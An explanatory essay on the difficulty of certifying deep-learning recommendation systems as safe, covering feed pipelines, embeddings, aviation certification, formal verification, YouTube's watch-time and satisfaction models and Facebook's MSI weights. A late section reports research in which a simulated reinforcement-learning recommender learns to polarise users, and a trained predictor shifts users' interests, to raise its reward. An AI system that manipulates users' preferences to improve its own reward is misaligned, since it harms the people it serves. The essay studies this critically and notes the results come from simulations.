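# Why deep-learning recommendation systems are hard to certify as safe, and what their engineers can say about how they behave

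## How a recommendation system works and what certifying one would require

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or advertisements, for each user. Such systems fill the main screens of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Pinterest. For about a decade, the large ones have relied on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's numerical values, called parameters, using records of people's past behavior. Engineers choose those records, what the network learns to predict (its objective) and the rules that surround the network, but they do not write the parameters, which may number in the billions or trillions.

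Parents, regulators and courts now ask whether such a system is safe. One way to answer would be certification, in which an assessor concludes from stated evidence that a given version of a system meets a specification under given conditions. Aviation authorities routinely require this of aircraft software. Nearly every term in that definition is hard to apply to a recommender, and the difficulties begin with how it assembles a feed.

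### One refresh of a feed

When someone refreshes a feed on their phone, the service has a few hundred milliseconds to pick perhaps ten items out of millions or billions. A large network cannot score that many items in that time, so companies split the work into stages. Meta (2023) lists the stages for Instagram's Explore page as retrieval, first-stage ranking, second-stage ranking and final reranking. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes much the same sequence and identifies it as the industry's common design over the past decade.

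Retrieval, or candidate generation, uses little computation to guess which items the later stages would rank highly. *Instagram Explore* (2023), a repost of Meta's account, notes that a service with unlimited computing power and time could rank everything. Usually several methods run in parallel. One fetches posts from accounts the user follows, another fetches whatever is popular nearby, and a third looks for items similar to the user's past choices. According to Meta's *ML Applications*, retrieval on its platforms cuts billions of items to thousands and then to a few hundred in hundredths of a second. An item that retrieval misses never reaches the ranking network, even if it would have ranked highly there.

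Ranking is where the expensive network comes in. At Pinterest, a service for saving and sharing images, the rankers for the two main feeds take the candidates one at a time and predict the probability that this user will save the item, click on it, share it or hide it, as Chen, Wang and colleagues describe in *PinFM* (2025). A ranking formula can then turn such predictions into one number. In its general form it is a weighted sum:

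$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_a w_a \, p_a(i)$$

Here $p_a(i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on item $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives to that action. Unwelcome actions get negative weights.

Take an item, with invented numbers, for which the network predicts a 20% chance of a click, 5% of a save, 1% of a share and 2% of a hide, and let the weights be 1, 4, 10 and −15. The score is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.20. A rival item with predictions of 30%, 2%, 0.5% and 1% gets 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.28 and goes above it. If somebody at the company now softens the weight on hiding from −15 to −5, the scores become 0.40 and 0.38, and the order flips. The network is the same in both cases. (Some services also put a predicted viewing time into the sum.)

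After scoring, the system applies rules written by people. A filter removes duplicates and items that the company's safety policy bars from recommendation, and a final re-ordering may separate two posts by the same account or make room for advertisements. People can read these rules, but a safety filter often depends on another trained model to label the items.

The service then logs what it showed, in which position, and how the user responded, such as by clicking, saving, or scrolling past after half a second. These logs are the training data for the next version. Tencent's training software, for instance, supports continual training on new logs. Because the logs contain no reactions to items the system left out, each version is trained largely on reactions to what earlier versions showed.

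Some companies have begun to merge the stages. *TGR* describes OneRec, a series of models from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that replaces retrieval and ranking with a single generator. It also describes Tencent's HiGR, which produces a whole list of items at once. HiGR learns to balance accuracy, user interest and diversity from pairs of better and worse lists. Engineers no longer add up per-item rewards by hand, so an assessor will find fewer hand-set weights to examine.

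### Embeddings and the size of the models

An embedding is a learned list of numbers that stands for a user or an item inside the model. The model can't use ID numbers directly because a network does arithmetic on its inputs, and IDs have no arithmetic meaning. Items 83,110,402 and 83,110,403 may have nothing in common. So the model stores each ID's embedding as a row in a table and looks it up whenever that ID appears. The survey *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) finds that most deep-learning recommenders pair such a table with a network, and the table holds the vast majority of the parameters.

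The rows typically start as random numbers. Each training step adjusts the rows used in a prediction to make that prediction slightly more accurate. After enough steps, items that attract the same people tend to have similar rows. The model is not given the topic of any video, such as football or dieting, and no column of the table is labeled with one.

Pinterest's PinFM encodes a user's past activity for the rankers. Chen and colleagues represent each item with 256 numbers, taken from eight tables that each hold 80 million rows of 32 numbers. Together the tables contain 8 × 80,000,000 × 32 = 20.48 billion parameters. Eight different hash functions scramble the item's ID, and each picks a row in one table. Pinterest's items can run into the billions, so they have to share rows. With one billion items, an average row would serve about twelve, assigned by the hash without regard to content.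 An engineer who prints one row would therefore see 32 numbers shared by about a dozen unrelated items. Only the combination of eight rows comes close to identifying an item.

PinFM is small by current standards. In an August engineering post, Meta (2026) reports that GEM, the central model behind advertising on Instagram and Facebook, has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of others, a ratio of roughly a thousand to one.

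These counts probably overstate how much there is to understand. *The trade-offs of model size in large recommendation models* (2022) starts from a standard benchmark model with about 100 gigabytes of embedding tables and 10 megabytes of everything else, and reaches the same target quality with tables of 10 megabytes. On Pinterest's data, however, Chen and colleagues got steadily better predictions of saves as they increased the number of rows from 20 million to 160 million. Compression of this kind does not make a model easier to interpret, because it makes more items share the same numbers.

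### What certification asks for

Aircraft software is a fairly clear example of what certification requires. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, a developer writes down requirements, traces each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, keeps everything under version control, and has the critical parts verified by people who did not write them. The authority then approves that software for that aircraft. This process depends on a specification, bounded operating conditions, evidence tied to a fixed version, and an assessor independent of the developer.

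Machine learning is hard to fit into this scheme in aviation too. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2024) has published guidance for systems that assist a human and for systems that make decisions under human oversight. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which means checking the data and the training process as well as the finished software. The work is unfinished, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, notes that developers must define the conditions in which the learned part will operate but get no further guidance on how to do so. A feed recommender, which picks items continuously without human review of each choice, would probably fall outside both of EASA's categories.

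The specification is the hardest of the four. A requirement for a flight-control computer might read "the control surface reaches the commanded angle within so many milliseconds", which an instrument can check. No instrument can measure whether a feed is good for a person. Companies instead use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters, and a system can meet its target for clicks or saves while doing badly on what the proxy stands for. The harm that worries people most may come from repetition. A rabbit hole, which is a long run of similar recommendations, can do damage even if every video in it is within the rules.

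A narrower requirement could be that at most five of any fifty consecutive items shown to an account registered to a minor may concern dieting. An assessor can test that, but needs a way to decide which videos concern dieting, which at this scale means using another trained model with its own errors. The limit also needs a justification for being five rather than two or fifteen. And the requirement doesn't cover loneliness, gambling or problems that emerge later.

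A recommender's operating conditions are also hard to specify. Aviation engineers call the bounded set of conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes ways to define one parameter by parameter. For a camera that finds runways, the parameters might include altitude, light and weather. A recommender's conditions include everything its users will upload. When Chen and colleagues added PinFM to Pinterest's home feed ranker without special handling for new items, the ranker became 3.4% better overall at including in its top three the items that users went on to save, but 24% worse for items less than seven days old. An assessor who saw only the overall figure would have missed that drop. The team found the drop because they looked for it, and extra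 training techniques turned it into a 12% gain.

Certification would also require a fixed version of the system, which is hard to pin down when the models are numerous and keep changing. *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public page that Meta updated in June 2026, says that the models behind Explore and their input signals "change frequently". *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that the production system on Kuaishou's advertising platform keeps learning while in use. In a March post about the model that ranks ads on Instagram, Meta (2026) says it plans to update the weights in place for "constant, real-time adaptation". That system already routes different requests to models of different complexity, so two people who refresh at the same moment may not get the same model. Instagram has about 1,000 models, according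 to Meta (2025), including ones that pick which comments to show and whom a user might tag in a photo. A write-up for the engineering conference @Scale (2025) describes sending updates for 20,000 recommendation models to millions of containers, the packaged copies of software that run on servers.

Even a model that has stopped learning may differ from the one that engineers tested. Pinterest compressed PinFM's tables after training, which shifted the stored numbers by 7.8% on the team's measure. A two-week A/B test, which gave the original and compressed models to randomly chosen groups of users, found no statistically significant difference. This is decent evidence that the compression did not hurt Pinterest's own metrics, but a safety certificate for the original model would not carry over to the compressed one unless the test also measured safety.

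If a company froze its recommender for a year, the feed would go stale within days, so an assessor could more plausibly certify the update process and require every new version to pass a fixed set of automatic tests before release. Companies already test new versions against business metrics before releasing them. Tencent ran each of its new rankers for two weeks on more than a million users a day, and Kuaishou gives a new advertising model 5% of traffic for seven days and reports the effect on revenue. Safety tests could use the same systems, but someone would still have to specify what counts as safe in order to write them, and a harm that builds up over months would not appear in a seven-day trial.

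Independence is the easiest requirement to meet through law, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to pay for yearly outside audits. The practical difficulty is access. An aircraft computer can be tested on a bench, but a recommender's behaviour depends on live users, the current stock of items and the latest logs. An outside assessor therefore either works inside the company's systems, with the company's help, or watches from the outside through test accounts.

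### Why formal verification does not settle the matter

Testing samples a system's behaviour, and there is a more ambitious approach that tries to prove things about all of it. In formal verification of neural networks, the analyst states a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the outputs, and a program tries to prove that every input that meets $P$ gives an output that meets $Q$. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes the problem as

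$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where $f$ is the network. For an image classifier, $P$ might cover every picture that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by no more than a slight change in each pixel, and $Q$ might be that the output is still "stop sign". There are far too many such pictures to test. The verifier instead reasons about whole regions of inputs and looks for a counterexample, an allowed input with an unsafe output. For networks built from straight-line pieces it can settle the question exactly, at least in principle, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains; in practice tools often compute outer bounds on the output to save time. If no counterexample exists, that is a real guarantee, and much stronger than a million passed tests.

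Size is the obvious obstacle to certifying a recommender. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), methods must scale to networks with millions of parameters, and PinFM has twenty billion. Several networks also take part in one refresh, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* reports that the field's standard specification language cannot express a property that involves several networks at once. Better tools may ease both problems.

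Better tools will not supply $Q$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) counts finding the right properties among the field's hardest and least discussed problems, and the lecture notes observe that if we could say what correctness means for a network, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Once somebody has stated the dieting rule, for example, an ordinary filter after the ranking stage can enforce it by counting, without a theorem about the ranking network, though the model that labels the videos remains a weak point. Properties of the network itself are easy to invent. One could try to prove that changing a single item in a user's history never moves a score by more than some small amount. That might be useful, but a feed could satisfy it and still show a fourteen-year-old three hundred similar videos in a row.

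*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes getting round the shortage of specifications by deriving them from the network itself. It uses patterns of active neurons as the condition on the input, which lets a verifier cover much larger regions than the neighbourhood of one example. This looks useful for checking consistency. But a pattern drawn from the trained network can show at most that the network treats some group of inputs alike, not that it treats them well. If the training objective was a poor proxy, the pattern will have the same fault.

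The formula above also doesn't capture the feedback loop in a rabbit hole. The network's output goes to a person, whose reaction becomes part of the next input. A proof about $f$ covers only one pass through the network. To cover a month of use, the analyst would also need a model of how people respond to what they see, and the guarantee would be no better than that model.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

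The "black box" often blamed for this difficulty covers several different obstacles. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, the lack of a usable account of why a system gives its outputs. The first is secrecy, as companies withhold their code, weights and data to protect their business or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the scale of machine learning and how it works. A learned model optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, and its computation does not break down into steps that match human reasons.

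These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court order or disclosure law can end secrecy by revealing, for instance, the weights in a ranking formula. A regulator that lacks expertise can hire engineers. Neither remedy does much about the opacity of the learned model, because even people inside the company who have the code and the training to read it face that problem. Arguments about platforms often confuse these kinds of opacity. A company may say that something is too complex to explain when it is only secret, and a critic may expect publication to explain what no employee could.

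Engineers at Pinterest measured how a training choice changed their recommendation system's behavior but did not explain why. In pretraining PinFM, Chen and colleagues had to choose which user actions to count as positive signs of interest. They judged each choice by how often users hid an item that the ranker had placed in its top three. Adding clickthroughs to saves alone reduced hides by 2.7%, but adding them to a broad set of actions shrank an earlier reduction from 4.1% to 1.8%. Some of this may be noise. Chen and colleagues offer no mechanism and remark only that choosing the positive actions well is "a non-trivial problem". Although they had the code, the parameters and two years of activity data, they found out which list worked better by training the model on each and comparing the results.

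## YouTube: training a recommender to predict viewing time

Like Pinterest's engineers, YouTube's had to choose which actions to count as signs of interest, though the two choices were only similar. Until 2012, the site's search results and suggested videos favoured whatever attracted clicks, which rewarded people who posted misleading titles and thumbnails. In March of that year the company changed its suggestions to favour viewing time, and in October it announced on its blog that it was doing the same for search.

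Between those dates YouTube explained its reasons in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Suggestions would favour videos that lengthened the visit, counting later views as well as the next one. Longer visits would bring creators more revenue. And if viewers watch more, the company wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". In the early results, viewers clicked less and watched more, and viewing time across the site rose immediately, as intended. But YouTube cited only viewing statistics, which are not evidence that viewers were happier.

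Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube uses such metrics to guide most of its business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff.

### How a classifier learns to predict seconds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the deep-learning system that YouTube built around this goal. One network generated candidate videos and another ranked them. The ranking network estimated the expected viewing time from each impression, meaning each appearance of a video on someone's screen.

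Training a network to output seconds directly tends to go badly, because most impressions get no click and therefore zero seconds, while a few lead to an hour or more of viewing and dominate the error. The team instead used logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no predictions, and changed how much each training example counts. A clicked impression has a weight equal to the number of seconds watched, and any other impression has a weight of 1.

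To see why this works, take $N$ impressions that look identical to the network. Suppose $k$ of them led to a click, and let $T_i$ be the seconds watched after click $i$. If the network assigns all of them the same probability $q$, the training loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log q \;-\; (N-k)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of $q$ that training aims for:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}$$

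The left side is the odds. The true mean viewing time per impression is $\sum_i T_i / N$, which has the same numerator and a slightly larger denominator. The odds therefore equal the true mean divided by $1 - k/N$, and when clicks are rare the two nearly coincide. (*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a practitioner's walk through the same algebra, starts from the reweighted data and the probability of a click in it.)

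Suppose a video gets 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks, and each click leads to 300 seconds of viewing. The total is 6,000 seconds, so the true mean is 6.0 seconds per impression. The learned odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.12. The fitted $q$ is 6,000/6,980, or about 86%, which isn't a click probability and has no natural meaning. The service doesn't use $q$. The last layer of the network outputs the logarithm of the odds, so the service exponentiates that output and treats the result as seconds.

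A rival video with a lurid thumbnail might get 100 clicks from 1,000 impressions, with viewers leaving within 20 seconds. A ranker trained on clicks would place it far ahead, because its click rate is 10% against the other video's 2%. A ranker trained on viewing time would place it behind, because it averages at most 2 seconds of viewing per impression against 6. In this example, ranking by viewing time fixes the clickbait problem that YouTube set out to solve.

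The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common, and it errs in favour of videos that people click on a lot. A video with a 20% click rate and a true mean of 6.0 seconds gets odds of 7.5. One with a 2% click rate and a true mean of 7.0 seconds gets 7.14 and ranks below it, which is the wrong order. (Counting every clicked impression a second time, as an unclicked one, would make the denominator $N$ and remove the error.)

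Engineers can thus say exactly what this output estimates and how far off it will be, which they can't do for most of a deep recommender. The derivation assumes that the network has enough data and flexibility to fit each group of similar impressions. It doesn't explain why the network predicts 6 seconds for one person and 40 for another. The output also covers one video at a time, whereas YouTube's stated aim in 2012 concerned the whole visit. Seconds per impression were a proxy for the length of the visit, which was a proxy for whether people were happy.

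### Adding satisfaction and correcting for position

Three years later, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described a ranker for the videos that YouTube suggests alongside the one a person is watching. They considered the gap between logged behaviour and real usefulness a critical problem for industrial rankers, since a person can click on a video and then dislike it. Their network predicts several behaviours at once, including signs of engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings.

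The system then combines these predictions into one score by what the team called weighted multiplication. The natural reading is

$$\text{score} = \prod_a \hat{y}_a^{\,w_a}$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ is the prediction for behaviour $a$ and $w_a$ its weight. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum, so it is a ranking formula of the usual kind with one difference: a prediction close to zero drags the whole product down, and a high score elsewhere can't easily make up for it. Engineers tuned the weights by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. The team did not publish them, so an outsider can't tell how many minutes of viewing a like is worth.

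A network that predicts many behaviours usually shares its lower layers among all the predictions. When the behaviours have little to do with each other, improving one prediction can worsen another. Kumthekar and colleagues instead gave the network several small sub-networks, called experts. For each behaviour, a learned gate takes a weighted average of the experts' outputs. In live tests with four experts, and no more computation than the shared design, time spent on recommended videos rose by 0.20% and satisfaction ratings in surveys by 1.22%. With eight experts and about two-thirds more computation, the gains were 0.45% and 3.07%. A shared network of that larger size gained only 0.1% and 1.89%. Both measures rose in every test, so increasing viewing time does not always reduce reported satisfaction.

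The gates also let the engineers plot which experts each prediction relied on. The satisfaction predictions tended to rely on a few of them, but the engineers did not say what any expert computes. When they trained across many machines, there was a 20% chance that the gates would collapse and leave most experts unused, which made some predictions worse. They fixed this by randomly switching off experts 10% of the time during training. Because the same code and data could produce a model with or without this fault, an assessor who had approved both would still have needed to examine each trained model. Larger models seem more likely to have this kind of problem. Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, reported that YouTube's larger and more sophisticated rankers are more prone to runs in which the training error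 grows instead of shrinking, which can leave the model unusable.

The 2019 team made one more change, to deal with position. People click more on whatever is near the top of a list, partly because it is near the top. A network trained on those clicks learns that the videos the old system favoured are good, and the next version favours them again. The correction splits the raw output into two parts:

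$$z = u(\text{user, video, context}) + b(\text{position, device})$$

A small side network learns $b$ and the main network learns $u$, both from the same logs. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing, so the score is meant to reflect only the video's appeal. This method raised the engagement metric by 0.24%, while the simpler method of feeding the position to the main network lowered it by 0.07%.

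The team's name for $u$, "user utility", overstates what it measures, which is an estimate of how people would behave if position made no difference. There is no independent record of true appeal to check the split against, and the live evidence that it works is a rise in engagement. Kumthekar and colleagues also acknowledged that some biases in the logs may be unknown and unpredictable, and that tests on logged data often disagreed with live results. An outside assessor with a copy of the model and the logs, but no live users, would have to rely on those tests.

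### What surveys can and cannot repair

Viewing behaviour can be an unreliable guide to satisfaction, so YouTube also surveys viewers. A later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes a measure called "valued watchtime". Viewers rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and only videos rated four or five count towards the measure. Most people don't answer, so YouTube used the responses it had to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered. The satisfaction figure the ranker receives is therefore usually a prediction too.

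People who answer satisfaction surveys differ from those who don't. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020) found that groups with higher response rates also gave higher ratings in a large survey dataset at Google. To correct for this, they trained the network to predict both whether someone will respond and how satisfied they are, and weighted each answer by the inverse of the predicted response rate.

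In an invented example, one group has 1,000 people, of whom 80% are satisfied and 10% respond. Another group has 1,000 people, of whom 40% are satisfied and 2% respond. The company receives 120 answers, 88 of them positive, and would conclude that 73% of viewers are satisfied. Weighting each answer from the first group by 10 and each from the second by 50 gives 1,200 satisfied viewers out of 2,000, or 60%, which is correct. Traverse and colleagues reported smaller errors for groups that seldom respond, no harm to the others, and higher user satisfaction in live tests.

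Reweighting fails if satisfaction itself affects who answers within a group. Suppose 1,000 people look alike to the model and half of them are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied half and 2% of the rest respond, the company gets 50 positive answers and 10 negative ones. The model can't distinguish the two halves, so every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 83%, when the true figure is 50%. A test on real survey answers wouldn't catch the mistake, because the people who never answer are missing from the test too.

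The survey also asks viewers to rate a video or a recent experience, so it can miss harm that builds up over many videos. If a viewer went down a rabbit hole and gave every video five stars, valued watchtime would count each one as a success. Asking about the past month might detect some of the harm, but a monthly answer is hard to turn into a training signal for any particular video.

### Why more viewing can mean two different things

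Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that viewing time, however well it is measured, can't reveal what people want, even to a company that cares only about its users' welfare. If they are right, surveys matter more. Their argument doesn't depend on the motives of real companies, which are a matter for the courts, as in the case that ended in a 2026 verdict against Meta and Google.

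Their comparison is a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues model such a person as two selves. After each item in a feed there is a probability $q$ that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item regardless. They call $p$ the content's "moreishness". Let $\bar v$ be the average value of an item to the reflective self and $W$ the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The expected number of items in a session, $T$, and the expected net benefit, $S$, are then

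$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as $S$ comes out positive; otherwise the person stays away altogether. In both formulas the first term covers the stretch that the reflective self wants. The second covers the stretch after it has had enough, when each further item costs $W$ and gives nothing back.

With $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, here are a starting feed and two ways to change it:

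| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Expected items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight, so an A/B test on session length would give them the same result, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes more than half the benefit. If $p$ rises further, to 5/6, sessions average ten items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the person quits, so a company using session length to guide its decisions would see steady growth and then suddenly lose the user.

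Content that is hard to stop watching isn't necessarily bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a case in which the more gripping items are more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. Which case applies depends on the content and can't be determined from session length. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, as the EU demands in its case against the company, it would also lose the information that viewing time provides about which content people value.

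The model is a simplification that treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a moral judgement as much as a psychological one, and assumes that people can predict how much good a visit will do them. Real platforms also record more than session length. The model would predict that some people stay for an hour but return only once a month, so that pattern is a hint, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of additional data could help to separate the cases. The ambiguity can probably be reduced, but only with evidence from outside the session, which the weighted regression of 2016 did not use.

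### When the system can gain by changing the user

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed while the system tried to predict them. Reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards which actions pay off over time, drops that restriction. Such a recommender maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, for instance a click, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma$ at zero, only the response to the current item matters. With $\gamma$ near one, an item that nobody clicks today can still be the best choice if it makes the user click more next week. The attraction for a company is obvious, since a service should care whether people come back. The trouble is that the sum treats a user who clicks more because the recommendations improved exactly like a user who clicks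 more because the recommendations changed what they like.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe this as a causal path in which a recommendation affects the user's hidden interests, those interests affect later clicks, and later clicks are the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if that path exists and influencing the interests raises the reward. They say a system "exploits" user tampering only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests.

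Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation in which a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user starts out clicking on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. In the simulation, showing users articles from the opposing side strengthens their preference for their own side, a simplified version of a finding from research on social media. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action.

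For a left-wing user, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. It then returned to left-wing articles and got clicks from a user who was now more polarised. It exploited tampering for every type of user except the centrist.

Showing a strong-left user some right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each one multiplies the user's click rate on left-wing articles by 1.1 (a figure made up for illustration), up to the simulation's ceiling of 75%. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate bring 12 clicks. Seven right-wing articles bring only 0.7 clicks but raise the rate to the ceiling, so the remaining 23 left-wing articles bring 17.25, for a total of about 18. The system polarises users, without anyone having programmed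 it to, because it maximises total clicks over 30 steps in a simulation where polarisation increases clicks.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already found something similar in a system that looks safer because it learns only to predict the next click. In their toy news service, showing an article on a topic always increases interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less. They trained a small network normally, then added population-based training, in which 20 copies learn in parallel and copies of the strongest periodically replace the weakest fifth. Accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted more, because the selection process favored networks whose users had become easier to predict. Among systems more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused more change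 at the same level of accuracy.

Both versions had the same objective, so an assessor who read only the statement "predict which article the user will click" would have approved both and missed what made them behave differently. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric is an incomplete specification, because the choice of learning algorithm also affects how the system reaches its goal. As a remedy, they tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but failed in the news simulation.

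The ordinary practice of testing variants on real people and keeping the winner is loosely similar to population-based training, since it also selects from outside the training loop. Kumthekar and colleagues, for example, used live results as well as logged data to set values such as the learning rate, and their live measures included time spent on YouTube. This kind of testing runs over far fewer rounds and usually doesn't start new variants from the winners' parameters, so the selection pressure is presumably much weaker, though nobody has shown how much weaker.

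Other researchers have tried to change the recommender's objective. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and others (2022) model the user's preferences explicitly and revise the reward to discourage the recommender from shifting users' opinions. A related proposal rewards the system for the engagement that a model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of actual engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the difficulty is that people also change on their own. If a user develops an interest in politics, a system tied to an old model of that user will keep withholding political content. Any such remedy needs a way to tell natural change from induced change, and they regard Carroll's work as progress on an open problem.

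None of this shows that YouTube or any other service manipulates its users in this way. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into their environment, and Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise built the polarising effect into their simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, whereas the deep version that a large service would need might never find it. Their simulation shows that tampering can be the best strategy. Whether a real system discovers it, with millions of items, noisy users and a much weaker effect per article, has to be tested.

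It would be hard to settle even from inside the company. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it differs from one trained in a world where recommendations don't change preferences, and engineers can't train on real people in such a world. They could instead randomly assign users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender for some months, then give both groups the same neutral feed and compare what they choose. This would show whether the long-horizon system changed people more, but not whether the change was how the system earned its reward or a side effect.

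### From video IDs to language models

*PLUM* (2025), a more recent paper from Google and YouTube, describes how to turn a pretrained language model into a recommender. The team gives each video a "Semantic ID", a short series of learned codes computed from its content, so that similar videos tend to share codes. They continue the language model's training on YouTube data, then train it to take a user's context and output the Semantic IDs of videos to recommend. The paper concentrates on retrieval, where the new model did better than a heavily optimised production model built on large embedding tables. A ranker can still score the retrieved videos.

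Using a language model with these codes makes the recommender easier to understand in some ways and harder in others. An engineer can list the videos that share a code and look for what they have in common, which would be pointless with Pinterest's hashed rows. But the codes have no labels, and the model uses all its layers to turn a person's history into a particular series of codes. It also brings associations from text unrelated to YouTube, so the company's logs are no longer the only source of what it has learned. A language model could also produce a fluent explanation of why it suggested a video, but that explanation would be another output, with no guarantee that it describes the computation behind the suggestion.

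The generator's scores are also harder to interpret than those of the 2016 ranker, whose output approximates seconds of viewing per impression. The generator is a language model, and its output is the probability of a series of codes. What a high probability means for the viewer depends on how the engineers chose and weighted the training examples.

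## Meta: the ranking formula in internal documents and court testimony

YouTube's engineers did not publish their hand-tuned weights, but some of Facebook's became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to American regulators and the press. The documents show how the company chose these weights and what its own researchers later learned about their effects. In 2026, Meta's executives and outside experts testified about similar choices.

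### Points for likes, comments and reactions

In late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. The company responded with a new ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points to each kind of action, including replies to event invitations, according to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Unlike YouTube, which had chosen to reward watching, Facebook now chose to reward people for responding to one another.

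The Wall Street Journal reported the point values, which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, an essay on the leak, quotes:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected, for instance as friends or as members of the same group.

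The team had little time to choose these numbers, because it built the first version in just over a month to have it ready for early 2018. CNN quotes an internal note from that December, according to which staff had asked how "rigorous research and science" could settle the weight of a like against a comment in so short a time. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking was already based partly on likes, comments and shares. She also said that significant internal and external research had led to MSI and that the company had tested various versions before launch.

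The note and the reply are compatible. A team can test several versions of a formula in a month and pick the one with the best results. But such a test measures how people react in the first weeks, and gives little evidence of what publishers will write once they learn what the new formula favours.

### What engineers can work out from a weight

In an example with invented numbers, post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from a user and a 1% chance of getting a comment, while post B's chances are 4% and 3%. If a like and a comment each count 1 point, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts 15 points instead, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, so B ranks first.

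The order changes at a weight that anyone can calculate. Write $l$ for the chance of a like and $c$ for the chance of a comment, and let a like count 1. Then B beats A when the weight $w$ on comments satisfies

$$w > \frac{l_A - l_B}{c_B - c_A} = \frac{0.10 - 0.04}{0.03 - 0.01} = 3$$

Any two posts have a threshold like this if one is more likely to get likes and the other is more likely to get comments. Raising the weight from 1 to 15 reverses the order of every pair whose threshold is between those values. An engineer with a day's logged predictions can count those pairs before any user sees the new feed.

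The calculation doesn't take into account what the posts are about. B might be a question about a lost dog or a false claim about a vaccine. To find out which kinds of post a higher weight promotes, engineers have to label a sample of the posts that moved up, or train another model to label them. Those labels show only the initial effect, because page owners who notice that arguments reach more people may start more of them. Engineers choose the weight and can test it, but they can't derive its effect on content from the formula, because that effect depends on what a very large number of people decide to write and read.

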